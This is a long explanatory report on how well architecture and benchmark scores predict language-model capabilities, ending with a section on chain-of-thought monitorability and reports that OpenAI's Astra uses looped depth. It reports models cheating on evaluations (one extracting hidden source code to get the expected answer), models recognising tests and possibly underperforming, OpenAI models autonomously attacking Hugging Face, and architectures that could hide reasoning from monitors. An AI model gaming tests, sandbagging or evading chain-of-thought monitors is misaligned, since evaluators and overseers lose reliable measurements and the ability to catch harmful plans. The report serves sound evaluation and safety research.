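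The reported gains may also be somewhat overstated. The researchers used the same 92 models to choose the features and to measure the final error, and repeating the analysis with 50 random seeds doesn't show how well the method would work on new models. Decision trees also can't predict scores outside the range they were fitted to. If no model in the collection scored above 80 per cent, the predicted score for a much larger model would still be about 80 per cent or lower.

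### Ranking models by contributor

*AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) analysed over 4,000 entries on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public table of scores on six benchmarks. It estimated how much of the variation in scores was associated with four labels: the benchmark, the architecture, the contributor who submitted the model, and the model's type, such as chat-tuned.

The benchmark accounted for 43 per cent of the variation in scores, because some tests are harder than others. The contributor accounted for 8.6 per cent, architecture for 4.2 per cent and the type of model for 1.9 per cent. The rest came from combinations of labels and unexplained variation. When the researchers also modelled the effect of size, the gap narrowed to 7.8 per cent for the contributor and 6.3 per cent for architecture. The contributor accounted for more variation than architecture in every check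 the researchers ran. Knowing who submitted a model would therefore be more useful for ranking these models than knowing its architecture label.

Contributors matter because they differ in data, compute and tuning methods. But the contributor label also reflects how well they document their models, and Hardy and colleagues warn against treating it as a cause. The architecture label may also combine several factors. On Hugging Face, which hosts the leaderboard, it usually names a family of code such as Llama or Mistral. Two families can have almost the same design while their original models were trained on different data, so even the 4.2 per cent may not be entirely due to architecture.

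In a separate analysis, Hardy and colleagues estimated a general ability score from the individual test answers. Mixtures of experts had lower general ability than other models with the same parameter count, by about as much as if they had one sixth as many parameters. This is roughly what we would expect if the leaderboard counts total parameters, since matched experiments show that mixtures of experts often do worse than dense models of the same total size. But this is only an association, and the contributors who submitted mixtures of experts may have differed in other ways.

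### Predicting a design before training it

Neural architecture search uses software to look for better network designs. Fully training every candidate would take too much computation, so researchers try to predict which ones are worth training. They can train each candidate briefly and extrapolate its progress, or fit a predictor to designs they have already trained. Zero-cost proxies need less computation. They pass a little data through the untrained network and measure, for instance, how strongly the weights affect the output.

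Researchers judge these predictors by rank correlation, which is 1 if a predictor puts all the designs in the right order and about 0 if its order is no better than chance. A common test collection, NAS-Bench-201, covers 15,625 small image classifiers, one for every way of assigning one of five operations to each of six connections. *Zero-Cost Proxies for Lightweight NAS* (Abdelfattah et al., 2021) reports a rank correlation of 0.82 for its best predictor on this collection.

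*A Deeper Look at Zero-Cost Proxies for Lightweight NAS* (White et al., 2022) found that simply counting a network's parameters or arithmetic operations was competitive with much more elaborate proxies for predicting test scores. For small language models, *LiteTransformerSearch* (Javaheripi et al., 2022) similarly found that the number of parameters in a transformer's blocks ranked designs well, regardless of how the search arranged those parameters.

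Cheng, Clark and Richardson (2025) tried to predict performance from a network's components in *Language Modeling by Language Models*. They had AI agents write new designs for the blocks of a language model, and trained small models with 1,062 of these designs. They reduced each design to a list of component names, such as "gated feed-forward network" and "rotary position encoding", leaving out how the components connect. A simple classifier used the lists to predict which of four levels each design's average benchmark score fell into.

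The classifier put 62 per cent of 212 unseen designs in the right level, compared with 55 per cent for always guessing the most common level. It missed all eight designs that belonged in the top level, which are the ones a developer would most want to find. The task was probably easier than predicting the level of a truly new design, because the agents developed most of their designs from five existing ones, so many of the unseen designs would have had closely related designs in the training set.

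Cheng and colleagues also compared their five best designs with five existing ones. Each model had 350 million parameters and was trained on 50 billion tokens. On nine tests, the best new design averaged 61.81 per cent and an ordinary transformer averaged 61.78 per cent. All ten averages were between 59 and 62 per cent. But scores on BLiMP, a test of grammar, ranged from 81 to 94 per cent. A design can therefore make a large difference to one ability while barely changing the average.

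Tokenizers also affect scores in ways that are hard to predict. A tokenizer is software that splits text into tokens. Developers choose it before training, but it is not part of the network. In *No Single Tokenizer Feature Reliably Predicts Downstream Language Model Performance*, Lopardo, Salim and colleagues (2026) examined 159 models in nine languages. They tested 27 existing measures of tokenizer quality, such as the average number of tokens per word, and a new measure of how well tokens match natural units of language. No measure consistently predicted performance across languages, tasks and groups of models. In one group, the new measure correlated fairly strongly with scores, but in the opposite direction from what the researchers expected.

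The choice of tokenizer affects test scores. Lopardo and colleagues tested a group of 14 trained models that differed only in their tokenizers and in the number of parameters needed to store the vocabulary. The models' average scores differed by 4.5 points, and their scores on one test of analogies ranged from 36 to 82 per cent. No measure of the tokenizers alone reliably predicted these differences. Architecture may likewise affect scores in ways that no simple list of features captures.

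### Why the effects are hard to separate

Developers choose a model's design, data and training methods together. Suppose two older models use one type of normalization and unfiltered web text, and both score 40 per cent. Two newer models use another type and filtered text, and both score 50 per cent. The change in normalization could be responsible for all, half or none of the difference, and nobody could work out which from these four scores.

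Grouped-query attention probably predicts higher test scores without causing them. It saves memory by having several attention heads share some of the vectors they store for earlier tokens, and there is little reason to expect it to make a model more accurate than full attention would. Yet Liu and colleagues found that models with grouped-query attention scored about 3.4 points higher than those without it, after adjusting for parameters, tokens and researchers' tendency to publish striking results. Many recent, well-trained models use this design, so it may only indicate that a model is new. The same could be true of two other popular design choices, which were associated with scores 1.5 and 2.3 points higher.

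A study also can't measure the effect of something that hardly varies. If almost every model in a study is a transformer, the study can't show how much using a transformer matters. Many entries on the Open LLM Leaderboard are modified versions of a few original models, and Liu and colleagues excluded mixtures of experts and every design other than the transformer. These studies therefore show only that the small differences among existing transformers predict little. Gundlach and colleagues found a very large effect because they compared transformers with a different architecture.

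Outside researchers can't include the leading closed models in a regression because their developers don't publish full designs, parameter counts or training data. A company could run the same analysis on its own models, since it knows every detail of them and can vary one choice at a time. But it would still have to extrapolate, because its next model is usually larger than those it has trained.

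### Forecasts of a ceiling

Some researchers make a much bolder kind of forecast, that a whole class of architecture will never reach a certain level of ability. The computer scientist Yann LeCun has argued for years that language models will not lead to human-level intelligence. One of his arguments concerns the way they write one token at a time. If each token has a probability *e* of taking the answer irreversibly off course, the probability that an answer of *n* tokens is correct is

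P = (1 − *e*)^*n*

If each token had a one in 1,000 chance of being wrong, an answer of 1,000 tokens would be correct 37 per cent of the time, and one of 10,000 tokens would almost never be correct.

LeCun's formula assumes that a model never recovers from a mistake. Suppose instead that a model has a 0.1 per cent chance of going off course at each token and, once off course, a 10 per cent chance at each token of correcting the mistake. Over a long answer, it would be off course only about 1 per cent of the time (0.001/0.101), however many tokens it writes. Reasoning models do correct some of their mistakes, as in the earlier example of a model that tries 5 and 5 before it finds 3 and 7. They learn to do this through training, and the same transformer could be good or bad at it. Unlike the theorems about constant depth, LeCun's formula therefore does not describe a limit of the architecture.

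In a 2022 interview, he made the more specific prediction that no model trained on text alone, however large, would learn that pushing a table also moves the objects on it, because nobody writes down anything so obvious. By the following year, chatbots could correctly say what happens to the objects. His prediction was more about training data than architecture, but it shows how quickly a forecast about what models can't learn can fail.

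The puzzles in ARC-AGI-2 provide a larger test. The ARC Prize Foundation released them in March 2025 to measure whether AI systems can learn a new rule from a few examples. Each puzzle shows small grids of coloured squares before and after a change, and the solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. People could solve the puzzles, but AI systems did very badly at first. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 3.0 per cent in May 2025, but the best AI score passed 90 per cent in 2026.

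This refutes any forecast that systems built around language models would stay near zero on such puzzles. It doesn't settle whether AI needed a "new paradigm", because people mean different things by the phrase. When ARC Prize began its competition in 2024, it argued that progress towards general intelligence had stalled and needed new ideas. The later scores are consistent with that view if training models to reason at length counts as a new idea. They count against it if the new idea had to replace the transformer, though not conclusively, because the developers of the leading models don't publish their full designs.

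A score above 90 per cent also doesn't show that a system can learn any new rule as easily as a person can, because developers can train models on the practice puzzles ARC Prize publishes and on many similar puzzles they generate themselves. The foundation has since released ARC-AGI-3, in which the system has to explore an interactive game without instructions.

These results leave LeCun's broader claims largely untested. He argues that a system needs to learn how the physical world works from video and other sensory data, and to plan by predicting the results of its actions. He often points out that a teenager can learn to drive with about 20 hours of practice. Scores on coloured-grid tests are poor evidence about that kind of learning. A better test would be whether a robot could learn an unfamiliar household chore from a few demonstrations, especially if researchers trained a language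 model and one of LeCun's preferred designs on the same data and compared them.

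## How well do test scores predict what a model can do?

A model that does well on one test usually does well on others, so forecasters can use its known scores to predict scores nobody has measured. They don't need to know how the model works, which makes the approach useful for closed models. These forecasts are often accurate when new models resemble earlier ones. When they mislead, it is usually because of a fault in the test, the harness or the scale, and knowing the architecture would rarely have helped correct it.

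### A few factors behind many scores

For *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024), Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto collected the scores of 77 models on eight common benchmarks. The models came from 21 families, each a set of models of different sizes that a developer trains in much the same way, such as Llama 2 with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. They looked for a few weighted averages of the scores that would preserve most of the differences between models. One average, which gives some weight to every benchmark, accounted for nearly 80 per cent of the variation. Adding two more, which emphasize reasoning and programming, brought the total to about 97 per cent.

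They then linked these factors to training compute and to scores on new tasks:

S ≈ θ_f · log C + ν_f

P ≈ σ(β · S + α)

S is the model's position on the factors, C is its training compute, and P is its score on the new task. β and α depend only on the task. θ_f and ν_f are specific to the model family and describe how efficiently it turns compute into capability, much as an effective-compute multiplier does for loss.

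θ_f and ν_f include the effect of a family's architecture, but they don't isolate it. If a developer gets more capability from the same compute, these values improve whether the gain came from switching to a mixture of experts or from cleaning up the training data. A forecaster who already has a model's scores doesn't need to separate the two causes, so Ruan and colleagues could include Mixtral alongside dense models. For a new family, though, the forecaster has no values for θ_f and ν_f until someone tests a few of its models.

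*Sloth* (Maia Polo, Somerstep and colleagues, 2024) reduced the number of tests needed. In its formula, each model family has its own starting level for each skill, but skills grow with parameters and training tokens at the same rate in every family, so testing one model is enough to forecast a larger one in the same family. The starting level accounts for everything particular to the family, including its architecture. The shared rate is a riskier assumption, because Gundlach and colleagues found that the transformer's advantage over older recurrent networks widened as compute grew. A new architecture whose advantage widened in the same way would do better at large scale than the formula predicts.

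The common factors may also be less informative than they seem. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) found that the main factor in such analyses is largely a stand-in for model size. Kearns built a statistical model in which size influences a set of capabilities, which in turn influence scores, with some measurement error. This model predicted scores on unfamiliar benchmarks better than Ruan and colleagues' approach.

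### One scale for many benchmarks

Developers often stop using a benchmark within a year or two because the best models get nearly everything right, so old and new models rarely take the same tests. The research organization Epoch AI gets around this with its Epoch Capabilities Index, which places models and benchmarks on a single scale. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, apply the standard formula for single test items to whole benchmarks:

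score = σ(α(C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is the steepness of the curve. The researchers estimated all three from 1,324 scores, which covered about a fifth of the possible pairings of 179 models with 38 benchmarks. To fix the scale, they gave the pronoun test WinoGrande a difficulty of 0 and an α of 1.

On this scale the original GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65. The formula predicts WinoGrande scores of 83 and 93 per cent, which are close because the test is easy for both. On a hypothetical harder benchmark with a difficulty of 2.65 and an α of 4, GPT-5 would score 50 per cent and GPT-4 only 1.5 per cent. If a new model scored 73 per cent on the harder benchmark, its capability would be about 2.90, and the formula would predict 95 per cent on WinoGrande even if nobody had run that test.

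The formula has no term for size, compute, release date or architecture, so a looped model and a dense one with the same scores on the same benchmarks get the same capability estimate.

### Measuring ability in hours

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, uses a unit that is easier to picture. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, skilled people first attempt a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR records how long they take. It then runs a model on the same tasks, usually six times each, and fits a curve that relates the chance of success to the human time:

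P = σ(β(log₂ *h* − log₂ *t*))

Here *t* is the time a person needs for the task, and *h* is the model's 50 per cent time horizon, the task length at which the curve predicts success half the time. If *h* is 2 hours and β is 0.6, the model has a 65 per cent chance of succeeding at a one-hour task and a 35 per cent chance at a four-hour one. Its 80 per cent horizon is about 24 minutes.

The horizon measures how difficult the tasks are, not how long the model works on them. When models succeed, they usually finish several times faster than people. A model's chance of success can also vary widely between tasks near its 50 per cent horizon. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes on METR's original tasks. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always solved about a third, never solved another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

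Ho and colleagues found that they could predict horizons from their capability scores. They fitted a line to about 60 per cent of the models that METR had tested, checked it on the others, and could account for 85 per cent of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon:

horizon in minutes ≈ e^(3.69C − 4.58)

METR (2026) published horizons for several of these models on both its original 170 tasks and an enlarged set of 228, so we can compare the formula with both sets of horizons. Horizons in the table are in minutes.

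| Model | Capability | Formula | Original tasks | Enlarged set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 1.60 | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2.22 | 37 | 56 | 60 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 2.26 | 43 | 86 | 101 |
| o3 | 2.51 | 108 | 94 | 121 |
| GPT-5 | 2.65 | 181 | 138 | 214 |

The formula predicts the OpenAI models' horizons well, but its prediction for Claude Opus 4 is only half the measured horizon. Ho and colleagues noticed that some of Anthropic's models are better at programming, and worse at tasks with images, than expected from their overall capability. METR's tasks are mostly about software, so a single capability score leaves out a difference that is relevant to predicting performance on them.

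### How accurate have the forecasts been?

Ruan and colleagues fitted their formulas to 47 models trained with no more compute than Llama 2 7B, then predicted the scores of 30 larger ones. They could often predict when a skill would appear, even from models that were barely better than chance at it. They also predicted GPT-4's scores on two tests of multi-step tasks using only much weaker models. They published their formulas in May 2024, and four months later the predictions held up well on 20 newer models, including Llama 3.1 405B. But the formulas predict one of a model's scores from its others, so someone had to build and test each new model first.

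Predicting how models that don't exist yet will perform is harder. In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) compared six methods, none of which requires information about the architecture. They fitted each method to older models and predicted the best scores among newer ones. Predicting benchmark scores directly from release date gave a typical error of 12.5 percentage points. Using release date to predict the main factor common to the benchmark scores, and then using that factor to predict each score, reduced the error to 8.2 points. Using training compute instead of release date gave an error of 10.5 points.

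In early 2025, Pimpale and colleagues also forecast scores on SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether models can fix real software bugs. They expected that by January 2026 the best systems would solve 87 per cent of the problems, and models in a simple harness would solve 54 per cent. Anthropic reported 80.9 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, so the first forecast was a little high. But the same model solved about 74 per cent in the minimal harness of SWE-bench's own leaderboard, 20 points above the second forecast. The researchers had warned that their method did not account for models that reason at length before answering.

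In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) forecast the highest score that developers are likely to reach with a given amount of training compute. For each benchmark, they drew a curve that should have 98 per cent of models below it, and checked it against models from the following months. On four of six benchmarks, the share below the curve stayed within 2 percentage points of 98 per cent. On difficult mathematics, later models beat the curve more often than expected. Zhang and colleagues point out that a new family of architectures could also push scores above the curve. Forecasters would learn that they had to refit the curve only after the new models had appeared.

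Ho and colleagues deliberately tested their method at a difficult point, September 2024. Extending the trend from then would have slightly underestimated the next year's progress, because reasoning models arrived just afterwards. Those models improved mainly because of new training and longer answers, so knowing how many layers the next model would have, or whether it would use a mixture of experts, would not have given the forecasters much warning.

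METR's time horizons have also grown faster than their long-term trend. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a METR staff member wrote in early 2026 that the trend since 2019 implied a horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. The writer's own month-old forecasts for software engineering already felt much too conservative. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's results in November. By then, the best models could complete tasks that take a person about a working week, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which relays a report by The Information. The update added longer tasks, so this figure isn't strictly comparable with the earlier projection.

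A forecast of this kind assumes that the next model will be broadly like the last, so a change in architecture can be a sign that the forecast may not hold. When METR judged GPT-5.1-Codex-Max to be a low-risk improvement on GPT-5, it relied partly on the absence of "risk-critical changes to affordances, architectures or training incentives". A major design change would have been a reason to test again from the beginning, even if it didn't show whether the results would rise or fall.

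### Faulty tests and leaked answers

In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of SWE-bench Verified and said the benchmark no longer usefully measured programming ability. OpenAI examined 138 problems that models had often failed to solve, out of 500 in the benchmark, and found that at least 59.4 per cent of them had tests that reject correct solutions. Those roughly 82 problems make up 16 per cent of the benchmark, so a perfect programmer could score only about 84 per cent. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training. A model that has memorised the published fix may pass even a faulty test, so a high score could reflect skill, luck or memory.

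METR has had to fix its own tasks too. When it enlarged its task set, it removed 15 tasks and changed 53, often because the instructions were confusing, the scoring had errors or the task was easy to cheat on. GPT-5's horizon rose 55 per cent and that of one early version of GPT-4 fell 57 per cent, mostly because of the new task set and chance. The estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, although the models had not changed.

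Knowing the architecture would not have helped with any of these problems. OpenAI had to read the tests to find the faults. A large model's size limits how much it can memorize, but that limit is far too high to rule out a leak, so evaluators need the training data, new questions or a comparison with scores on related tests to detect one. However, Zhang and colleagues found no clear evidence that leaks had inflated leading models' scores on a 2025 mathematics competition.

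### When a model cheats

Even a well-designed task can produce a misleading score if the model cheats. When METR (2026) tried to measure OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested in its standard harness. METR counts a model as cheating if it exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

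METR calculated the 50 per cent time horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating | Horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range |

METR rejected all three as reliable measurements. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* compares the result to a bathroom scale that shows 130 pounds when someone is barefoot and over 3,000 pounds when they wear boots. METR still concluded that the model was not far ahead of its rivals in software and research skills, but it based this on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and on the long-term trend, in effect replacing the measurement with a forecast.

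The most accurate figure depends partly on what the evaluator wants to know. An employer who wants working software should count an answer obtained by cheating as a failure. Someone who worries that a model could break out of a restricted environment may learn more from the cheating than from the task itself. Neither can tell from the network's design which attempts involved cheating. To find out, METR needed reviewers to read records of what the model did.

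Long tasks make these problems worse because a few results have a large effect on the estimate. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described the enlarged task set as nearly saturated, and METR later warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. METR had measured human completion times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and it estimated the times for the others.

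### The same model in two harnesses

The ARC Prize Foundation tested GPT-6 Astra on the interactive games of ARC-AGI-3 in September 2026. The model scored 62.7 per cent in the foundation's standard harness, which is the same for every developer's models. It scored 99.9 per cent in a second harness, which used features OpenAI designed to manage what the model keeps in its context during a game.

In an earlier example from Pimpale and colleagues, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33 per cent of SWE-bench Verified in their simple harness and 62.2 per cent in the best public one. Smaller changes have less predictable effects. When METR moved its original tasks to new testing software, Claude Sonnet 4.5's estimated time horizon rose from 122 to 164 minutes and o3's fell from 94 to 78, though the uncertainty in each estimate was much larger than the change.

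Astra had the same architecture in both harnesses, so the architecture can't explain why its scores differed by 37 points. It might have helped evaluators decide what to test, though. If they know how much text a model's attention can cover, they can work out when a harness will have to shorten or summarize a game's history, and try several ways of doing so. They would still have to run the tests to find out how much the scores differ.

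### Which model answered?

Evaluators sometimes can't be sure which network they have tested. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, ChatGPT used a router to send each request to either a fast model or a slower one that reasoned at length. The router failed for part of the first day, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said this made GPT-5 seem much less capable.

Suppose the fast model solves 50 per cent of a test and the slow one solves 80 per cent, whichever questions they get. If the router sends 30 per cent of the questions to the slow model, the product scores 59 per cent. If it sends 80 per cent there, the product scores 74 per cent, although neither model has changed. A company could change the router after an evaluation, leaving the published score out of date.

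Other products fall back to a second model when the first fails or refuses to answer. Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, listed its leading entry in September 2026 as "Claude Opus 5.5 (max with fallback)". If a safety filter sends virology questions to a weaker model, a low virology score may reflect that model's ability and show little about the stronger one's.

Information about the design of the product, rather than the network, would correct this error. The most useful evidence is a record of which model answered each question, or direct access to each model. For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR received both the final model and a "railfree" version, which presumably lacked some of the usual safeguards.

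### Scales without equal units

Progress since 2024 looks like a fairly straight line on Epoch's scale and an exponential curve on METR's. Gregory Lewis argued in August 2026 that the two graphs show nearly the same thing with different vertical axes, and that equal steps on either axis don't represent equal gains in capability. The formula that connects the scales supports his first point, because each increase of 0.19 in Epoch's capability score doubles METR's time horizon. Steady growth in the score therefore corresponds to exponential growth in the time horizon.

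Lewis gives the example of Claude Opus 4.6, which had a time horizon of 719 minutes, compared with 293 for Opus 4.5. If each minute represented the same amount of capability, that one upgrade would have been a bigger advance than all AI progress up to Opus 4.5. By Ho and colleagues' formula, the upgrade was an advance of about 0.24 units, less than a quarter of the distance from GPT-4 to GPT-5.

Epoch's units are not obviously right either, because they depend on the S-shaped curve having the same basic form for every benchmark. With an α of 1, a rise from 50 to 73 per cent counts as the same gain as a rise from 73 to 88 per cent. Another curve could fit the scores about as well and give different gains. Scores are therefore better evidence of which model is more capable than of how much more capable it is, or of whether progress is speeding up. Lewis suspects that the apparent acceleration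 in 2024 came partly from newer tests that separate reasoning models more sharply.

The choice of scale can also affect policy. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* examines whether developers with small budgets will catch up with the leading companies. It finds that they always catch up on measures with an upper limit, such as accuracy, but may fall further and further behind on measures without one. For example, a model that makes a mistake in 1 per cent of steps and one that does so in 0.1 per cent differ in accuracy by less than one percentage point, but the first makes a mistake about every 100 steps on average and the second about every 1,000.

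Architecture offers no better unit, since even opaque serial depth doesn't measure what a network achieves with its steps.

### Work that is hard to mark

Most of these tests use tasks that a computer can mark. Such tasks are also the easiest to train models on, because reinforcement learning needs a way to tell good answers from bad. Scores may therefore rise faster than a model's ability to do work where success is hard to define.

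METR's November update tried to measure how well test scores predict what a model can do. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. Earlier that month, METR had estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice their previous rate on well-defined tasks, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (Infobae, 2026) reports METR's warning that this estimate might overstate the real improvement because the tasks were easy to check.

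Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* makes the stronger criticism that forecasts based on METR's time horizons greatly overestimate the length of real research tasks that models can complete, and that the gap is growing. It uses data from inside OpenAI and Google. Researchers choose which jobs to give a model, so these data don't measure its limits the way a test does. But they are evidence against assuming that a model with a 40-hour horizon can do any job that takes a person a week. The gap probably comes from the models' training and the choice of tasks, and a description of the network would not show either.

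### When cheaper attention looked just as good

In one case, architecture pointed directly to a weakness that standard tests had missed. Full attention compares each token with every earlier one, so a text of 1,000 tokens takes about 500,000 comparisons and a text of 100,000 takes about 5 billion. Linear attention avoids this by keeping a summary of fixed size and updating it with each token. The summary can't preserve everything. A summary of a million bits, for example, can't store 100,000 random tokens of 17 bits each, which would need 1.7 million bits.

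The company MiniMax used linear attention in seven of every eight layers of its model MiniMax-Text-01. *Why Did MiniMax M2 End Up as a Full Attention Model?* (2025) explains that this mixture had seemed as good as full attention alone on standard benchmarks such as MMLU, but at larger scale it showed clear weaknesses in complex reasoning that combines several pieces of information. MiniMax designed tests for these weaknesses and improved the mixture until it matched full attention on them. But the company couldn't be sure that these tests would still predict performance in bigger models, or that there were no other hidden weaknesses, so it gave its later model, M2, full attention in every layer.

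An evaluator who knew about the fixed-size summary, and not just the average of the standard scores, would have had good reason to test whether the model could find and combine details scattered through a long text.

Moonshot AI, another Chinese company, came to the opposite conclusion in *Kimi Linear* (2025). It trained a model with three layers of linear attention for each layer of full attention, and compared it with a full-attention model trained on the same 1.4 trillion tokens. Both had 48 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active. The mixed model scored higher on short and long texts, and ran much faster on very long ones. Moonshot used a larger share of full attention than MiniMax had, and a more refined rule for discarding information from the summary. The companies also used different models and tests, so their results don't show which of these differences mattered.

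Both designs mix linear and full attention, so a forecast based only on that fact would have been wrong about one of them. The architecture was useful for choosing which test to run, but it predicted the result poorly. MiniMax's experience is also a reason to repeat Moonshot's comparison using larger models and harder reasoning tasks.

### Does the model recognize the test?

All these methods assume that a model behaves the same way in a test as it does elsewhere. METR observed GPT-5.6 Sol reasoning about its evaluation environment, but a model may recognize a test without mentioning it in its written reasoning. Developers have begun to look for signs of this recognition in models' activations. The system card Anthropic released with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025 describes internal patterns associated with recognizing a test. When researchers suppressed these patterns, the model behaved somewhat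 worse in some tests. Anthropic's 2026 system cards also describe signs of recognition that appear in the activations but not in the written reasoning.

Evidence that models recognize tests is mainly about propensities, since a model that recognizes a test may behave better than it otherwise would. It also matters for capabilities if the model deliberately underperforms. Neither the test score nor the architecture would show this recognition, because the patterns behind it develop in training.

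## Does architecture reveal risks that test scores miss?

A benchmark score shows whether a model solved a problem, but not how much of its reasoning people could read. Two models may get full marks for fixing the same bug, one after writing 2,000 tokens of working and the other after writing 20. Someone checking the second model for signs of misbehaviour has much less to read. Architecture limits how much reasoning a model can do without writing anything down, so evaluators can use it to roughly predict this difference before testing. Tests designed to measure readability, though, can show much more about a particular model.

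Developers use chains of thought to supervise AI agents. In July 2026, several OpenAI models autonomously attacked the company Hugging Face. According to Peter Wildeford of the think tank AI Policy Network, reading the models' chains of thought was one of the only ways to work out what had happened (Kahn, 2026, *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model could make future*). OpenAI has said that its monitoring system would probably have caught the attack if it had been running (Davies and Bearman, 2026, *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*).

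### Why hard problems leave a written trace

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) sets out the argument that links architecture to readable reasoning. Its co-authors included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Two of them later disagreed publicly about Astra. They were Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the forecasting nonprofit AI Futures Project.

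Some researchers argue that the most serious harms would take a lot of planning. A standard transformer can do only so much reasoning in one forward pass, so to plan at length it has to write down intermediate results. People can read this text, and a monitor, usually a second AI model, might spot a harmful plan in it before the first model carries it out. If a new architecture lets a model do the same planning internally, the monitor may have nothing to read.

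The claims in this argument have different kinds of support:

| Claim | Support |
|---|---|
| The most serious harms require long reasoning | Assumed: likely for many harms, but an open question |
| In a standard transformer, a long enough chain of reasoning must pass through written tokens | Proved from the layout of the network |
| A particular model cannot do a particular task without writing | Measured, one model and task at a time |
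| People can understand what the model writes | Observed in current models, but training could change it |
| The text reveals misbehaviour | Often observed, never guaranteed |
| A model that can reason internally will write less | Predicted, with limited evidence so far |

The proof relies on the fact that a model's number of layers limits how many successive steps it can perform in one pass. The model can carry information from its last layer back to its first only by writing a token, so a longer calculation has to continue in text. But the proof doesn't show which real tasks need more steps than one pass allows. To find out, researchers have to stop a model from writing out intermediate steps and test which tasks it can still do.

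Some harmful actions need very little reasoning. An agent must track many amounts and dates to carry out a fraud over several weeks, but it may need only one command to delete a company's records. Monitoring the chain of thought is therefore better suited to catching elaborate plans than sudden damage.

Korbak and colleagues believe that people can read current chains of thought because models first learn from ordinary human text and keep using words in much the same way. Later training could make the chains of thought harder to follow, even without any change in architecture. Reinforcement learning that rewards only correct final answers does nothing to keep the reasoning readable, and a penalty for long answers may teach a model to leave out important steps.

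Models also write out reasoning when they don't need to. Researchers have caught models cheating because the chain of thought openly described it, but Korbak and colleagues say it is unclear how often the models needed to write this down and how often they did so only out of habit. The distinction matters because architecture affects only whether a model needs to write out its reasoning. If a model can do a harmful task without doing so, a harmless-looking chain of thought is weak evidence that the model is safe. This will be true of more tasks as models do more reasoning in a single pass.

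The concern extends beyond any one company or design. Sheffield and colleagues write that some changes in architecture could make models' reasoning much harder to monitor, citing *Loss of Oversight*, a May 2026 report from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI).

### Reports of a looped Astra

About two days before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, the technology publication The Information reported that the model used recurrent depth. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, wrote that if the report was true, OpenAI seemed to be crossing one of the AI industry's few red lines. Wildeford called the design "potentially reckless". Several experts told Kahn that they were less worried about Astra itself than that other companies might copy the technique and take it further.

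A looped transformer does extra computation before each token, but it can still write a chain of thought, as Raschka explains. Astra writes one, although it is often short. Kahn's article describes a looped transformer as a model whose only readable output is its final answer, and some of the alarm may have come from this misunderstanding.

Pachocki replied that "confused reporting" could set off a race towards models that nobody can monitor. He said the depth of the computation graph in OpenAI's leading models, including Astra, was "within a factor of two of GPT-4". He agreed that chain-of-thought monitoring was fragile and getting worse, but said this was "for reasons not contingent on architecture changes" and promised to explain them later. Kokotajlo answered that even if OpenAI went no further, others might, and urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry standard.

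OpenAI has therefore confirmed a limit on Astra's depth, but not how Astra reaches that depth. Kahn writes that Pachocki and other OpenAI researchers said the company had limited its use of looping, which would imply that Astra uses some. But Pachocki doesn't mention looping in the published statement. Davies and Bearman, who reviewed developments through October 2026, conclude that OpenAI "has not categorically confirmed" the design. They add that no leading model is confirmed to use an architecture that reasons in internal vectors instead of text.

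If GPT-4 had 100 layers, a factor of two would allow Astra anywhere from 50 to 200 layers of processing per token. Astra could reach 200 with 200 separate layers or by running 100 layers twice, so the statement is compatible with looping but doesn't show it. The real numbers are unknown because OpenAI has not published GPT-4's depth.

Pachocki's comparison with GPT-4 may also understate the recent increase in depth. Sheffield and colleagues think OpenAI's best models before Astra may have been about as deep as GPT-4 or somewhat shallower, so Astra could be two or three times as deep as they were. For example, if its predecessor had two thirds of GPT-4's depth and Astra has twice GPT-4's depth, Astra is three times as deep as its predecessor. In ordinary open models, depth grows so slowly with size that tripling it would take about 81 times as many active parameters.

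Even a threefold increase is small compared with what a long latent chain of thought would add. Pachocki's statement rules this out for Astra if he counted every path that avoids readable text. If he counted only the layers used for one token, Astra could still have longer hidden paths across tokens, as in looped models whose passes share a KV cache.

### What OpenAI measured

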